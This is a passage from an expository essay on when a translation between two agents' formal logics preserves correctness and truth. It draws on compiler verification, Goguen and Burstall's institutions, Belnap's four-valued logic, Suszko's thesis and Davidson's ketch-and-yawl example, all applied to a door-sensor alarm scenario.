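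Simulation in the direction of condition 4 is still useful because it is often easier to prove. Compiler writers commonly show first that the compiled program can match each step of the source program. They can then reverse the simulation if the compiled program is deterministic and the source program can accept any input. The same reasoning suggests that condition 4 would be enough if δ's program always has a single possible response and the translation of γ's program never stops early or refuses an input. δ's program then cannot do anything extra. This is true of y₀ but not of y\*.

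Basic correctness requires the source and target to have the same kinds of events, which is often unrealistic. A source language might have the values "true" and "false" where the target has only numbers. Abate and colleagues therefore allow any relation between source traces and target traces. A compiler is correct with respect to this relation if, for every trace t of a compiled program, the source program can produce some trace s that is related to t. They show how different relations handle different mismatches:

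- **Different values.** "False" corresponds to 0, and "true" corresponds to every positive number. The compiler translates "true" as 1, but a compiled program that receives 7 must also treat it as "true".
- **Undefined behaviour.** Some source programs contain errors for which the language prescribes no result. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, guarantees that the compiled program behaves properly up to such an error, after which it may do anything.
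- **Limited memory.** A compiled program may run out of memory, which cannot happen in the source language. CakeML, another verified compiler, guarantees that its behaviour matches the source up to that point.

This freedom can again make correctness trivial. If every source trace is related to every target trace, every compiler is correct. Every compiler is also correct under a subtler relation, which relates s to t whenever some program produces s and its compiled version produces t, because that relation is defined using the compiler's own output.

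Abate and colleagues provide a way to find out how much a given relation guarantees. For a source property S, let τ(S) be the set of target traces related to at least one trace in S. For a target property T, let σ(T) be the set of source traces whose related target traces all belong to T. Their theorem is that, for any relation between traces, these three statements are equivalent:

1. The compiler is correct with respect to the relation.
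2. Whenever a source program has a property S, its compiled version has τ(S).
3. Whenever a source program has σ(T), its compiled version has T.

If every source trace is related to every target trace, τ(S) contains all target traces unless S is empty, so the compiler guarantees nothing. Under the relation for limited memory, σ(T) is empty if T forbids running out of memory, so reasoning about the source program cannot establish T. Computing τ(S) and σ(T) shows which properties a translation preserves.

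In more recent work, researchers want a description of the compiled program as well as a guarantee about its behaviour. Abate, Liotati and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation*, give the example of a program that adds 1 to a variable x. Its specification is that if x contains n beforehand, it contains n + 1 afterwards, and that the program uses no other variable. The compiled program has no variable x. It loads a number from a memory cell into a register (a small store inside the processor), puts 1 into a second register, adds the two and stores the result in the cell. Even if we know the two programs behave alike, we don't yet have a specification for the compiled one.

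To obtain it, the researchers use a simulation that also tracks what each program may use. Reading x must match loading from the cell, and writing to x must match storing in the cell. The steps that involve registers have no counterpart in the source, so the source program waits while they happen. In the resulting specification, if the program may use both registers and the cell contains n beforehand, the cell contains n + 1 afterwards. All other memory cells stay the same. The researchers proved this kind of result for a whole compiler, including programs whose parts are verified and compiled separately, and checked the proofs by computer. The method works for statements about what a variable contains, but an arbitrary statement about the source program may have no counterpart for the compiled one.

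Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's definition has no such link between sentences and programs. Apart from the condition on the empty string, each condition concerns only sentences or only programs. A translation can therefore match x₀ with y₀ and still translate "the alarm sounds at 0", which is true of x₀, as "the sensor has two readings".

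## Preserving validity: programs that make sense and sentences true in every model

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas call a program valid when it has a meaning in every world of the specification K. This sense is easy to confuse with two others. A programmer might expect a valid program to meet its specification, and a logician calls a sentence valid when it is true in every model. The eight conditions on a translation preserve validity only in the first sense.

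### Programs that run and programs that work

Condition 8 requires a translation to send valid programs to valid programs. It does not distinguish the working alarm y₀ from y₁, which in the actual world, w, sounds when the door is shut, because both programs run in every world of K.

Suppose that at stage 2 γ has checked the sensor, holds not-A and runs the working alarm x₀. δ holds B ("1 means shut") but has carelessly left y₁ running. Consider this map:

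- not-A goes to B, and A goes to not-B.
- x₀ goes to y₁, x₁ goes to y₀, and x\* goes to y\*.
- The empty string goes to itself.

The map meets all eight conditions. Condition 4 holds because y₁ is the program that δ is running, and condition 8 holds because y₁ makes sense in both worlds. The map therefore translates a working alarm as a faulty one, even though it translates the sentences as we would expect.

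The hypothesis that comes with a program can imply that the program is correct, because the truth of a sentence can depend on which program the agent runs. For example, let G be the sentence "the alarm sounds exactly when the door is open". In w, G is true for an agent that runs y₀ and false for one that runs y₁. If an agent's hypothesis is true and entails G, its program is correct.

Adding sentences about the alarm to an agent's language may not be enough to expose a faulty program. In Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's web developer example, a formula is true only if the program satisfies it and the world allows it. Under this rule, when δ runs y₁ in w, "the alarm sounds at 1" is false because the task forbids it, and "the alarm is silent at 1" is false because it misdescribes the program. δ can't truthfully admit the fault, so completeness doesn't require it to, and δ still counts as mature.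 We could exclude this case by requiring a mature agent's theory to contain G. δ's maturity would then guarantee that its program is correct, but the translation would not, because condition 7 would still allow γ's version of G to translate as B.

### Sentences true in every world

The sentence C ("the sensor has two readings") is true in both worlds of K, so it is valid in the logician's sense. B is true only in w. The eight conditions allow C to translate as B, because condition 5 compares truth values in only one world for each agent. Condition 8 covers every world for programs, but no condition does the same for valid sentences.

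We could add the condition that every sentence true in all the worlds of K must have a translation that is also true in all of them. This would prevent C from being translated as B. It would not rule out the trivial translation between mature agents, which could meet the condition by translating every truth as C.

G can also be valid for an agent, even though no single alarm program works in both worlds. The careful agent runs y₀ in w and y₁ in v from stage 1 onwards, so at each of these stages G is true for it in every world of K. G is valid here because of how the agent chooses its program.

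### Changing the notation

To preserve truth in every model, logicians usually translate models as well as sentences. In *Institutions*, Goguen and Burstall (1992) built this into a general definition of a logical system. Computer scientists were using a growing number of logics, and each theorem prover tended to have its own. Goguen and Burstall wanted to prove general results once, for all these logics, and to find out when someone could safely use a theorem prover for one logic on sentences translated from another.

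They called such a system an institution. It has four parts:

- Signatures, which are vocabularies, together with changes of notation from one signature to another.
- Sentences for each signature. A change of notation translates sentences of the old signature into sentences of the new one.
- Models for each signature, which interpret its symbols. A change of notation turns each model of the new signature into a model of the old one.
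- A satisfaction relation, which settles which sentences are true in which models.

Let φ be a change of notation. Write φ(s) for the translation of an old sentence s, and back(m) for the old model that φ obtains from a new model m. The satisfaction condition is that, for every s and m:

φ(s) is true in m exactly when s is true in back(m).

Goguen and Burstall summarise the condition in a slogan: "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

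Groups provide a simple example. A group is a set with an associative operation for combining any two members, a neutral element that leaves every member unchanged, and an inverse for each member. Some mathematicians write the operation as + and the neutral element as 0, while others write them as · and 1. Let φ change the first notation into the second. It translates

x + x = 0 for every x

as

x · x = 1 for every x.

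The numbers 1 and −1 with ordinary multiplication are a model of the new notation. We turn this into a model of the old notation by keeping the two numbers and letting + stand for multiplication and 0 for the number 1. The translated sentence is true in the first model because 1 · 1 = 1 and (−1) · (−1) = 1, and the old sentence is true in the second model for the same reason. If we start instead with the positive real numbers under multiplication, both sentences are false, because 2 · 2 is not 1.

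The models move in the opposite direction to the sentences because φ defines the old symbols in terms of the new ones. Anyone who knows what · means can use φ to work out what + should mean. The reverse may be impossible, because if the new notation also had a symbol ≤ for an ordering, a model of the old notation would not determine how to interpret ≤.

A translation also turns models of the target theory into models of the source theory when the two theories have different kinds of object, as in the translation from lines to points. *Semantic Metalogic Redux* describes the general construction, in which we take the objects that satisfy a formula and merge those that the translation treats as equal.

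### When entailment carries over

The satisfaction condition guarantees that a translation preserves entailment over all models. Suppose r entails s in the old notation, and let m be any new model in which φ(r) is true.

1. By the satisfaction condition, r is true in back(m).
2. Since r entails s, s is also true in back(m).
3. By the satisfaction condition again, φ(s) is true in m.

So φ(r) entails φ(s). If s is true in every old model, steps 2 and 3 alone show that φ(s) is true in every new model, so the translation also preserves the validity of sentences.

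The converse can fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* gives the example of a change of notation that replaces two propositional variables, p and q, with a single variable, r. In the old notation p does not entail q, but both translate to r, which entails itself. The translation adds this entailment because every model of the new notation yields an old model in which p and q have the same truth value. No new model yields the old counterexample, in which p is true and q is false.

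If every old model comes from some new model, the translation is conservative. Suppose that φ(r) entails φ(s), and let m be an old model in which r is true. Some new model n has back(n) = m, so φ(r) is true in n. Then φ(s) is also true in n, and therefore s is true in m. The change from additive to multiplicative notation meets this requirement because we can rewrite any model of one as a model of the other.

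This matters when we borrow a theorem prover from another logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can translate a conjectured entailment into a logic with better tools and try to prove it there. But a proof in that logic supports the original conjecture only if the translation has not added the entailment.

Some critics in computer science have argued that half of the satisfaction condition would be enough, namely that if φ(s) is true in m, then s must be true in back(m). Defenders reply that almost all the general results about institutions need both halves. The proof above uses the critics' half in step 1 and the converse in step 3. In the door example, the weaker condition would allow C to translate as B for any choice of the map on worlds, because C is true in every world. A valid sentence could then translate as one that is not valid.

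### Which worlds correspond at the door

We can treat the agents at the door as part of an institution. Each agent at a given stage has a signature, the worlds of K are the signature's models, and a sentence is true in a world when it has the value t there for that agent. Like local entailment, this does not distinguish false sentences from meaningless ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension of institutions to more than two truth values, which could separate the two.

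A translation from γ to δ now needs a map on worlds, back, as well as a map on sentences. For each world in which we evaluate δ's sentences, back gives the world in which we evaluate γ's. There are four such maps on the worlds w and v. In the table, we assume that δ's language contains B, C and their negations. The last two columns show the only translations of A and not-A that meet the satisfaction condition.

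| back(w) | back(v) | A translates as | not-A translates as |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | v | not-B | B |
| v | w | B | not-B |
| w | w | not-C | C |
| v | v | C | not-C |

If the map sends each world to itself, we get the obvious dictionary. If it swaps the worlds, we get the reversed dictionary, which turns γ's false theory into δ's true one. B is true in w, and A is true in back(w), which is v. B is false in v, and A is false in back(v), which is w. So the satisfaction condition holds even though A is false and B is true in the actual world.

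The reversed dictionary fails the eight conditions when both outputs come from w, but the repaired map, which sends both A and not-A to B, meets them. The repaired map fails the satisfaction condition for every choice of back, since no world makes both A and not-A true. Neither test is simply stricter than the other. The eight conditions apply to one world for each agent, chosen in advance, while the satisfaction condition covers a whole range of worlds and lets us choose how to match them.

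The satisfaction condition also allows a trivial translation. If both worlds map to w, every sentence of γ that is true in w can be translated as C, and every sentence that is false in w as not-C. If we also require every world to have some world mapped to it, only the first two rows of the table remain. Both are conservative translations, but they give A opposite meanings.

Suppose instead that both agents must keep the same worlds, so that back(w) = w and back(v) = v. The satisfaction condition then requires each sentence to have the same truth value as its translation in every world of K, so A must translate as not-B. Whether the false theory stays false therefore depends on the map on worlds.

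In the group example, the change of notation determined how to turn one model into another. The same is true here if a world is just an assignment of truth values. Once we translate A as B, we have to send the world where B is true to the world where A is true, so w goes to v. Each dictionary comes with its own map on worlds, and the satisfaction condition requires only that the dictionary and its map fit together. To justify sending w to itself, we have to add that both agents are talking about the same door and sensor.

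### Using the sensor to fix the match

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman's theory of information flow applies the same condition beyond sentences and models. In their theory, a classification consists of tokens, types, and a relation specifying which tokens are of which types. An infomorphism from one classification to another sends types forward and tokens back. A token of the second classification must be of the translated type exactly when the corresponding token of the first is of the original type. Goguen and Burstall similarly state their condition for relations in general, with the relation between models and sentences as a special case.

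In the sensor example, the match between tokens is not arbitrary. One classification has the sensor at different moments as its tokens and "reads 0" and "reads 1" as its types. The other has the door at different moments as its tokens and "open" and "shut" as its types. The door at each moment is sent to the sensor at the same moment. In w, sending "reads 1" to "shut" and "reads 0" to "open" then gives an infomorphism, because the sensor reads 1 exactly when the door is shut. Sending "reads 1" to "open" does not. The second assignment could be made to work by matching moments when the door was open with moments when it was shut, but then we could learn nothing about the door's present state from the sensor. Comparing the sensor and the door at the same moment, as the careful agent did, rules this out.

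Ciocoiu and Nau (2000), in *Ontology-Based Semantics*, relate the languages of two AI knowledge bases by interpreting both in a shared theory, or ontology. Within one language, they count a set of sentences S₂ as a partial translation of S₁ if every model of S₁ is a model of S₂, and as a full translation if the converse also holds. Models of different languages may have different structures, so they can't be compared directly in this way. Ciocoiu and Nau therefore extract a model for each language from every suitable model of the shared ontology and compare the extracted models.

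Suppose one language can express "Anne is Bill's grandmother" and the other only "Anne is Bill's ancestor". The shared ontology describes parents, ancestors and sexes. It interprets a grandmother as a female parent of a parent, so the ancestor sentence is a partial translation of the grandmother sentence. The grandmother sentence is not a partial translation of the ancestor sentence, because Anne might be Bill's mother. Ciocoiu and Nau prove that a sentence S₂ is a partial translation of a sentence S₁ exactly when the interpretation of S₂ follows from the interpretation of S₁ together with the ontology. They present this as an effective way to check translations, but for first-order theories in general, a search for a proof may run forever when no proof exists, so it can confirm a partial translation more reliably than it can reject one.

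They also explain that if each language has its own ontology, a computer that matches terms by their axioms alone can mistranslate them. The axioms for motherhood might require that nobody is their own mother and that nobody has two mothers. The relation between a whole number and its successor satisfies these axioms too, so a computer could translate "successor" as "mother". The reversed dictionary is wrong in the same way, because it matches A and B by their pattern of truth values, regardless of what they are about. In a shared ontology for the door, we would interpret A as "the sensor reads 1 exactly when the door is open" and B as "the sensor reads 1 exactly when the door is shut". If the ontology also includes the assumption that exactly one of these is true, A translates as not-B, even for someone who doesn't know which is true.

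This solution requires a shared vocabulary rich enough for both agents, as Ciocoiu and Nau acknowledge. It also depends on interpreting each agent's words correctly. If we misinterpret A in the shared ontology, we can derive a wrong translation without making any logical mistake.

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas suggest in their conclusion that institutions could help in reasoning about their agents' logics. They cite a doctoral thesis by Maria Dimarogkona, then forthcoming, as an attempt to recast Arageorgis's original framework using institutions. This would make it easier to check condition 7, which requires every sentence in γ's theory to translate to a sentence in δ's theory. Under the satisfaction condition, a translation preserves entailment over K, so if γ's hypothesis translates to a sentence in δ's theory, the rest of γ's theory does too.

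Dimarogkona, Stefaneas and Angius (2025), in *A Meta-Logical Framework for the Equivalence of Syntactic and Semantic Theories*, apply institutions to scientific theories. Some philosophers describe a theory as a set of sentences, others as a class of models. We can go from a set of sentences to all the models in which they are true, and from a class of models to all the sentences true in every one of them. If a set of sentences contains all its consequences, going to the models and back returns the same set. Dimarogkona and her colleagues use this correspondence to argue that the two descriptions are equivalent.

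Dimarogkona and colleagues count two theories as equivalent if a reversible change of notation turns each into the other. By this standard, γ's theory {A} is equivalent to δ's theory {B}, because the reversed dictionary translates each into the other. But they add that the formal part of a theory leaves out its empirical interpretation. Following the philosopher Patrick Suppes, they propose to connect the formal part to the data through a series of theories about experiments. In the door example, that connection would have to include the careful agent's test, whose result agrees with B and contradicts A.

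## Must a sentence keep its truth value?

The careful agent's test shows that A ("1 means open") is false and B ("1 means shut") is true. The most direct way to stop A from translating as B is to require every sentence to have the same truth value as its translation. If u₁ is γ's truth assignment and u₂ is δ's, the requirement is that, for every sentence s in γ's language,

u₁(s) = u₂(f(s)).

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas considered this condition but chose condition 5, which requires only local entailment to carry over. They kept the weaker assumption that every agent uses the same three truth values. We need some such assumption to require that a sentence keep its truth value, but it doesn't guarantee that the sentence will, just as two examiners can use the same set of grades and still give an essay and its translation different grades.

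Pitsiladis and Stefaneas had two reasons for not requiring a translation to preserve truth values. The requirement would make it harder to add more truth values, perhaps for only some of the agents. It would also prevent a mature agent from correctly reinterpreting a less mature agent's false theory.

The point about false theories follows from condition 7, which at stage 1 requires the translation of γ's hypothesis, A, to belong to δ's theory. A is false and δ's theory contains only truths, so no map that preserves truth values can meet this condition. The same reasoning applies to any false hypothesis in γ's language, and δ only has to be correct, not fully mature. If δ were also wrong and held not-B, the obvious dictionary would preserve every truth value and carry γ's theory into δ's.

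If a translation had to preserve truth values, small mistakes would be as serious as large ones. An agent might hold the conjunction of a thousand separate beliefs as its hypothesis. If one of them is false, so is the conjunction, and no map that preserves truth values could translate the agent's theory into a correct agent's theory. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas therefore had good reason to look for a weaker condition.

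### Three kinds of map

Condition 5 turns out to be only slightly weaker. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas do not say so, but it follows from their definitions that any map f that meets conditions 2 and 5 does one of three things:

- It preserves the truth value of every sentence.
- It sends every sentence to a truth.
- It sends every sentence to a falsehood.

The proof relies on two features of local entailment. A false sentence locally entails every sentence, and every sentence locally entails a true one.

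1. Suppose some false sentence r has a true translation. Since r locally entails every sentence s of γ's, f(r) locally entails f(s). But f(r) is true, so f(s) is true as well. Every sentence therefore goes to a truth.
2. Suppose some true sentence s has a false translation. Every sentence r of γ's locally entails s, so f(r) locally entails f(s). Since f(s) is false, f(r) is not true, and condition 2 ensures that it is not meaningless either. Every sentence therefore goes to a falsehood.
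3. If neither of these happens, every false sentence goes to a falsehood and every true sentence goes to a truth.

Conversely, all three kinds of map preserve local entailment, because a truth entails any truth and a falsehood entails any falsehood. The door example contains one map of each kind. The obvious dictionary preserves truth values, the repaired map sends both A and not-A to B, which is true, and the only translation back from δ to γ at stage 1 sends both B and not-B to A, which is false.

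Condition 5 therefore allows a map that truth-value preservation rules out only if the map erases the difference between truth and falsehood. When γ's hypothesis is false and δ is mature, only these maps remain. Condition 7 requires the hypothesis to have a true translation, so by step 1 every remaining map translates all of γ's sentences, including those that contradict one another, into true sentences. Since δ is mature, its theory contains all these translated sentences.

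If the agent with a thousand beliefs makes a single mistake, about the battery, then "The door is made of steel" and "The door is not made of steel" must both translate as truths, even though the agent was right about the door. It is hard to call this a correct reinterpretation. If δ has understood what γ believes, γ should have been able to say something that δ would count as wrong, but such a map translates everything γ could say as true.

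We could also resolve the conflict by keeping truth values fixed and dropping condition 7 for false theories. The obvious dictionary would then translate A as not-B, a sentence that δ understands and rejects. We would no longer be trying to make γ's theory true, but δ would learn what γ believes and could point to the test that refutes that belief.

### Entailment over the specification

Local entailment is a problem because a false sentence locally entails every other sentence. Entailment over the specification K is stricter, and A does not entail not-A over K. We could therefore change condition 5 to require that a translation preserve entailment over K instead.

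There are four ways to map A and not-A to B and not-B. The table compares them at stage 1 in w, where γ's theory is {A} and δ's is {B}.

| A goes to | not-A goes to | Keeps truth values | Preserves local entailment | Preserves entailment over K | Carries γ's theory into δ's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-B | B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | not-B | no | no | yes | yes |
| B | B | no | yes | yes | yes |
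| not-B | not-B | no | yes | yes | no |

If a map must keep truth values and carry γ's theory into δ's, none of the four qualifies. If it must preserve local entailment instead, only the map that sends both sentences to B qualifies. Entailment over K also allows the reversed dictionary, which sends A to B and not-A to not-B. That map makes γ's theory true and its denial false, so it comes closer to what Pitsiladis and Stefaneas seem to have wanted.

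A map of this kind exists whenever γ's false hypothesis is true in some world of K and δ has two suitable sentences. Let v be a world where the hypothesis is true, and let δ's language include C ("the sensor has two readings"), which is true in every world, and not-B, which is false in w. Translate each of γ's sentences as C if it is true in v, and as not-B otherwise. The map works for the following reasons:

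1. Suppose r entails s over K and r is true in v. Then s is true in v too, so both translate as C, which entails itself.
2. Suppose r entails s over K and r is not true in v. Then r translates as not-B, which entails both of the possible translations of s, because C is true everywhere.
3. Every sentence in γ's theory is true in v, because the hypothesis is. So the whole theory translates as C, which belongs to δ's theory.

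At the door, this map sends A to C and not-A to not-B. It turns γ's mistaken claim about the wiring into a trivial truth about the sensor, though it doesn't make everything true. Changing to entailment over K therefore allows better reinterpretations but still doesn't exclude trivial ones.

If γ's hypothesis is false in every world of K, the change doesn't help. Suppose γ holds not-C, which contradicts the specification. (We again apply condition 7 only to sentences in γ's language, because not-C also entails every meaningless string.)

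1. Since not-C is true in no world of K, it entails every sentence of γ's over K.
2. If f preserves entailment over K, f(not-C) entails every translated sentence over K.
3. By condition 7, f(not-C) belongs to δ's theory, so δ's hypothesis entails it.
4. Entailment over K is transitive, so δ's hypothesis entails every translated sentence. If δ is correct, they are all true.

A and not-A then both become true again, even though γ's mistake was about the number of readings. A hypothesis that contradicts itself has the same effect.

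The number of mistakes δ can reinterpret without this collapse therefore depends on how much the specification leaves open. If both agents had received the wiring diagram as part of their task, K would contain only w. Entailment over K would then be the same as local entailment, and the mistaken belief about the wiring would no longer be true in any world the agents allow. We could avoid this by comparing sentences over a larger set of worlds than K, including worlds where the sensor has three readings. But then the translation would have to preserve entailment in worlds both agents have ruled out.

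### Adding truth values

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas suggest that further truth values might help to describe a program that is "fit for use", meaning that it satisfies enough of its specification to serve its main purpose. They mention bilattices, which are sets of truth values with two orderings, one for truth and one for information. The simplest useful example comes from Nuel Belnap, who wanted a logic for computers that receive incomplete or conflicting reports. In Belnap's logic, a computer may have received reports that a sentence is true, that it is false, both or neither. These are its four truth values:

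| Value | Reports received | Place in the truth order | Place in the information order |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | true | top | middle |
| Both | true and false | middle | top |
| Neither | none | middle | bottom |
| False only | false | bottom | middle |

According to *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025), Belnap was the first to identify the two orders and to stress how useful the four values are for reasoning by computer.

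Fitting's *Bilattices Are Nice Things* (2002) describes a more general construction. A sentence's value is a pair of sets, the people in a group who call it true and the people who call it false. Someone may belong to both sets or to neither. The value rises in the truth order when people add positive opinions or drop negative ones, and it rises in the information order when people add opinions of either kind.

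With tests in place of people, this construction can represent fitness for use. Suppose an alarm must sound when the door is open, stay silent when it is shut, and keep working in a power cut. One program passes the first two tests and fails the power-cut test. Another passes the same two, but nobody has yet tried it in a power cut. For the claim that the program meets its specification, the values are:

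- First program: ({open, shut}, {power cut})
- Second program: ({open, shut}, {})

The claim about the second program is higher in the truth order because there is less evidence against it, but lower in the information order because we know less about the program.

If two agents use different sets of truth values, a sentence may be unable to keep its value in translation. Fitting gives an example with six values, each combining one of two grades of evidence for a sentence with one of three grades against it. One of them, "true with doubts", means solid evidence for the sentence and weak evidence against it. An agent with only Belnap's four values has no exact equivalent, because "true only" leaves out the doubts and "both" exaggerates them.

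Such differences can arise even when the agents belong to one system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* gives the example of a central computer that collects verdicts from several computers, each of which uses Belnap's four-valued logic. One may report that a sentence is true only, while another reports that it is both true and false. The central computer has to record which of the four verdicts it has received, so it needs a value for each of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of verdicts.

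### The same values with different uses

Truth-value preservation can also go wrong when two agents have exactly the same values. In a many-valued logic, we have to choose which values count as true for the purposes of entailment. Logicians call these the designated values. A sentence r locally entails a sentence s if s has a designated value whenever r does. Marcos, in *The Value of the Two Values*, compares three ways to choose them from Belnap's four:

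- Only "true only" is designated.
- "True only" and "both" are designated.
- Every value except "false only" is designated.

Suppose γ designates the values "true only" and "both", while δ designates only "true only". In an inspection log, every report supports the sentence q, but the reports conflict on r, so q is true only and r is both true and false. For γ, q locally entails r because both sentences have designated values. If a translation preserves these values for δ, the translation of q has a designated value but the translation of r does not, so the entailment fails.

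In the original framework, a map that keeps every truth value always preserves local entailment. With additional values, it preserves local entailment only if the agents also agree on which values to designate. Marcos similarly warns about using the same signs for the values of different logics. The two middle values are grades of truth if every value except "false only" is designated, but grades of falsity if only "true only" is designated.

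This supports Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's worry about adding truth values. Before we require a sentence to keep its value, we have to decide which of γ's values correspond to which of δ's. Condition 5 doesn't require this decision, because it compares γ's sentences only with one another and δ's only with one another. It treats truth the way condition 6 treats the meanings of programs, which may also differ in kind between agents.

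Truth pluralists, who believe that sentences about different subjects can be true in different ways, face a similar problem. If an argument has premises about two subjects, it seems that a valid inference must preserve some generic kind of truth that both subjects share. Strollo (2021) compares this generic truth to the designated values of many-valued logic and argues that a strong pluralist can avoid committing to it. A translator who relies on condition 5 can leave this question open, but one who requires a sentence to keep its truth value has to assume that γ's truth and δ's truth are the same or at least correspond.

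Condition 5 pays for this flexibility by ignoring most of what the new values record. The proof about the three kinds of map still works if we replace "true" with "designated" and "false" with "undesignated". So even a map that never turns a designated value into an undesignated one, or the reverse, can change values freely within each group. Suppose both agents designate "true only" and "both". Two more sentences in γ's log are p, which the reports agree is false, and s, which nobody has examined. A map may then change the values as follows:

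| Sentence | Value for γ | Value of its translation for δ |
|---|---|---|
| q | true only | both |
| r | both | true only |
| p | false only | neither |
| s | neither | false only |

The map preserves every local entailment, but it turns an agreed truth into a disputed claim and an unexamined claim into a refuted one.

### Suszko's thesis

In the 1970s, the Polish logician Roman Suszko argued that "there are but two logical values, true and false", even in many-valued logics. He regarded the other values as algebraic values, which sentences may refer to but which play no separate part in determining what follows from what. Chemla and Egré (2017), in *Suszko's problem*, describe this as a distinction between a truth value's referential role, which concerns the status of a particular sentence, and its inferential role, which concerns the logical relations between sentences.

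A simple construction supports the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suszko's Thesis* explains that we can turn any many-valued model into a two-valued one by assigning 1 to each sentence with a designated value and 0 to every other sentence. Entailment depends only on whether each sentence's value is designated, so the same entailments hold in the new model. Suszko's result covers all consequence relations that meet Alfred Tarski's three conditions: every sentence follows from itself, adding premises never removes a consequence, and consequences of consequences are themselves consequences.

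The two-valued model usually lacks one useful feature of the original. In Belnap's logic, the value of a sentence determines the value of its negation:

| Value of s | Value of not-s | s after reduction | not-s after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False only | true only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | neither | 0 | 0 |

After the reduction, knowing that s has the value 0 no longer tells us the value of not-s. The reduced model is therefore not truth-functional, since the values of simple sentences don't determine the values of the compound sentences built from them. *Two's Company* (2005) treats the choice between having only two values and keeping truth-functionality as a trade-off to settle on practical grounds. Chemla and Egré identify a class of logics for which a different reduction gives us both.

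Michael Dummett had made a similar point in 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values*, he thought we should distinguish between different designated values, or between different undesignated ones, only if a truth-functional account of complex sentences requires it.

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's sentences are strings without grammar, so their framework has no complex sentences to give us this reason. It uses truth values to determine an agent's language, its theory and whether it is correct and complete. For these purposes we only need to know which sentences are meaningful and which are true, not which kind of truth they have. New values could still affect what evidence an agent receives, because what the evidence contains depends on the application. But they would matter for translation only if we gave the sentences a grammar or chose a different kind of entailment.

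### Other kinds of entailment

Grzegorz Malinowski objected to Suszko's thesis by separating "not true" from "false". Someone testing a hypothesis may want to know which conclusions are acceptable given premises that nobody has rejected, even if nobody has accepted them. Malinowski's q-entailment therefore requires the conclusion to be true whenever the premises are not false. If some sentences are neither true nor false, we can't reduce this relation to two values. Roy, Basu and Chakraborty (2024), in *Suszko's Thesis and Many-valued Logical Structures*, show more generally that whether the thesis holds depends on what we count as a semantics.

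The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four kinds of entailment that coincide when every sentence is true or false but may otherwise differ. We can test whether any of them would let δ reinterpret a false theory without making everything true. Suppose sentences may be true, false or undecided, and the negation of an undecided sentence is also undecided. Let h be γ's hypothesis, and suppose its translation must be true. For each kind of entailment, the table shows which values the translation of not-h can have if f preserves local entailment of that kind.

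| Kind | r locally entails s when | not-h, if h is false | not-h, if h is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-entailment | if r is true, s is true | true | true |
| f-entailment | if r is not false, s is not false | true or undecided | true or undecided |
| q-entailment | if r is not false, s is true | true | true, undecided or false |
| p-entailment | if r is true, s is not false | true or undecided | true or undecided |

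The same argument shows that none of the four allows a false hypothesis h to become true while its denial becomes false. A false sentence always entails a true one, so a false h entails not-h, and the translation of h must therefore entail the translation of not-h. Since a true sentence never entails a false one, the translation of not-h can't be false if the translation of h is true.

This argument also covers entailment by the truth order, on which r locally entails s if the value of s is at least as high as the value of r. In Belnap's logic, with "true only" and "both" designated, this definition gives the same entailments over all assignments of values as the definition in terms of designated values. The two definitions differ in a single world, where a "true only" sentence entails a "both" sentence by designated values but not by the truth order. The argument still applies because "false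 only" is below "true only" in the truth order. If the reports on h conflict or are missing, h and not-h have the same value, so each entails the other. A map that preserves the truth order and gives h the value "true only" must then give not-h that value too.

The table's one exception is for undecided hypotheses under q-entailment. An undecided sentence does not q-entail its own denial, so the translation of h can be true while the translation of not-h is false. At stage 1, γ has read the sensor but has not looked at the door, and its evidence fits both worlds. In the framework, truth values depend on the world, and A is false in w even though γ cannot tell. If truth values depended instead on what γ's evidence supports, A and not-A would both be undecided, and the reversed dictionary would preserve q-entailment in w.

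Using q-entailment throughout the framework would also change what an agent's theory contains, because q-entailment is not reflexive, as Chemla and Egré point out. A sentence that is undecided in some world of K does not q-entail itself over K, so if an agent held such a sentence as its hypothesis, the agent's theory would not contain that hypothesis. Condition 7 would then no longer require the hypothesis to have a true translation, and δ could translate it as a sentence that δ rejects.

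## How a false theory can be reinterpreted as true

The reversed dictionary translates A ("1 means open") as B ("1 means shut"), which turns γ's false theory into δ's true one. Some conditions on translation allow this map and others forbid it, but whether it is right depends on what γ means by "open". If γ uses the word for doors that δ calls shut, then A means the same as B, and γ was right about the sensor. If γ uses the word as δ does, then γ was wrong about the sensor, and translating A as B hides the mistake.

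In the example, A is false in w by assumption, so γ is mistaken. But δ cannot read γ's truth assignment and has to use what γ says and does to decide whether γ is mistaken.

### Telling a different word from a mistake

δ can test the two explanations by showing γ the door. In the table, the words "open" and "shut" have δ's meanings unless they are in quotation marks.

| What happens in w | If γ uses "open" for shut | If γ is wrong about the sensor |
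|---|---|---|
| γ looks at an open door | γ calls it "shut" | γ calls it "open" |
| γ sees that the open door reads 0 | γ keeps A | γ replaces A with not-A |
| Someone reverses the wiring and γ checks again | γ replaces A with not-A | γ returns to A |

The third test shows whether two sentences stay matched when the facts change, since sentences that agree now might not agree later. Freire's example is "the king of France is bald". France has no king, so nobody counts the sentence or its translation as true. If France acquired a bald king, speakers of both languages should start to accept their own version of the sentence. In the door example, reversing the wiring makes B false. If γ stops accepting A at the same time, A translates as B. If γ then accepts A again, A translates as not-B.

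γ has already taken the second test. By stage 2 it had looked at the door and changed its hypothesis from A to not-A, as we would expect if it had been wrong about the sensor.

γ's program is also evidence. At stage 1 it ran x₁, which sounds the alarm at 1. If γ already believed that 1 means shut, it was deliberately sounding the alarm when the door was shut. That would make sense only if γ had also misread the word "open" in its instructions. δ therefore can't interpret A alone. A reading that makes the belief true may make the program senseless.

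### Charity, humanity and leaving errors alone

Donald Davidson gives a similar example in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". A ketch and a yawl are sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. If a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", they may have mistaken it for a yawl. But if they had a clear view, they more likely use the word "yawl" differently than you do and have made no mistake about the mast.

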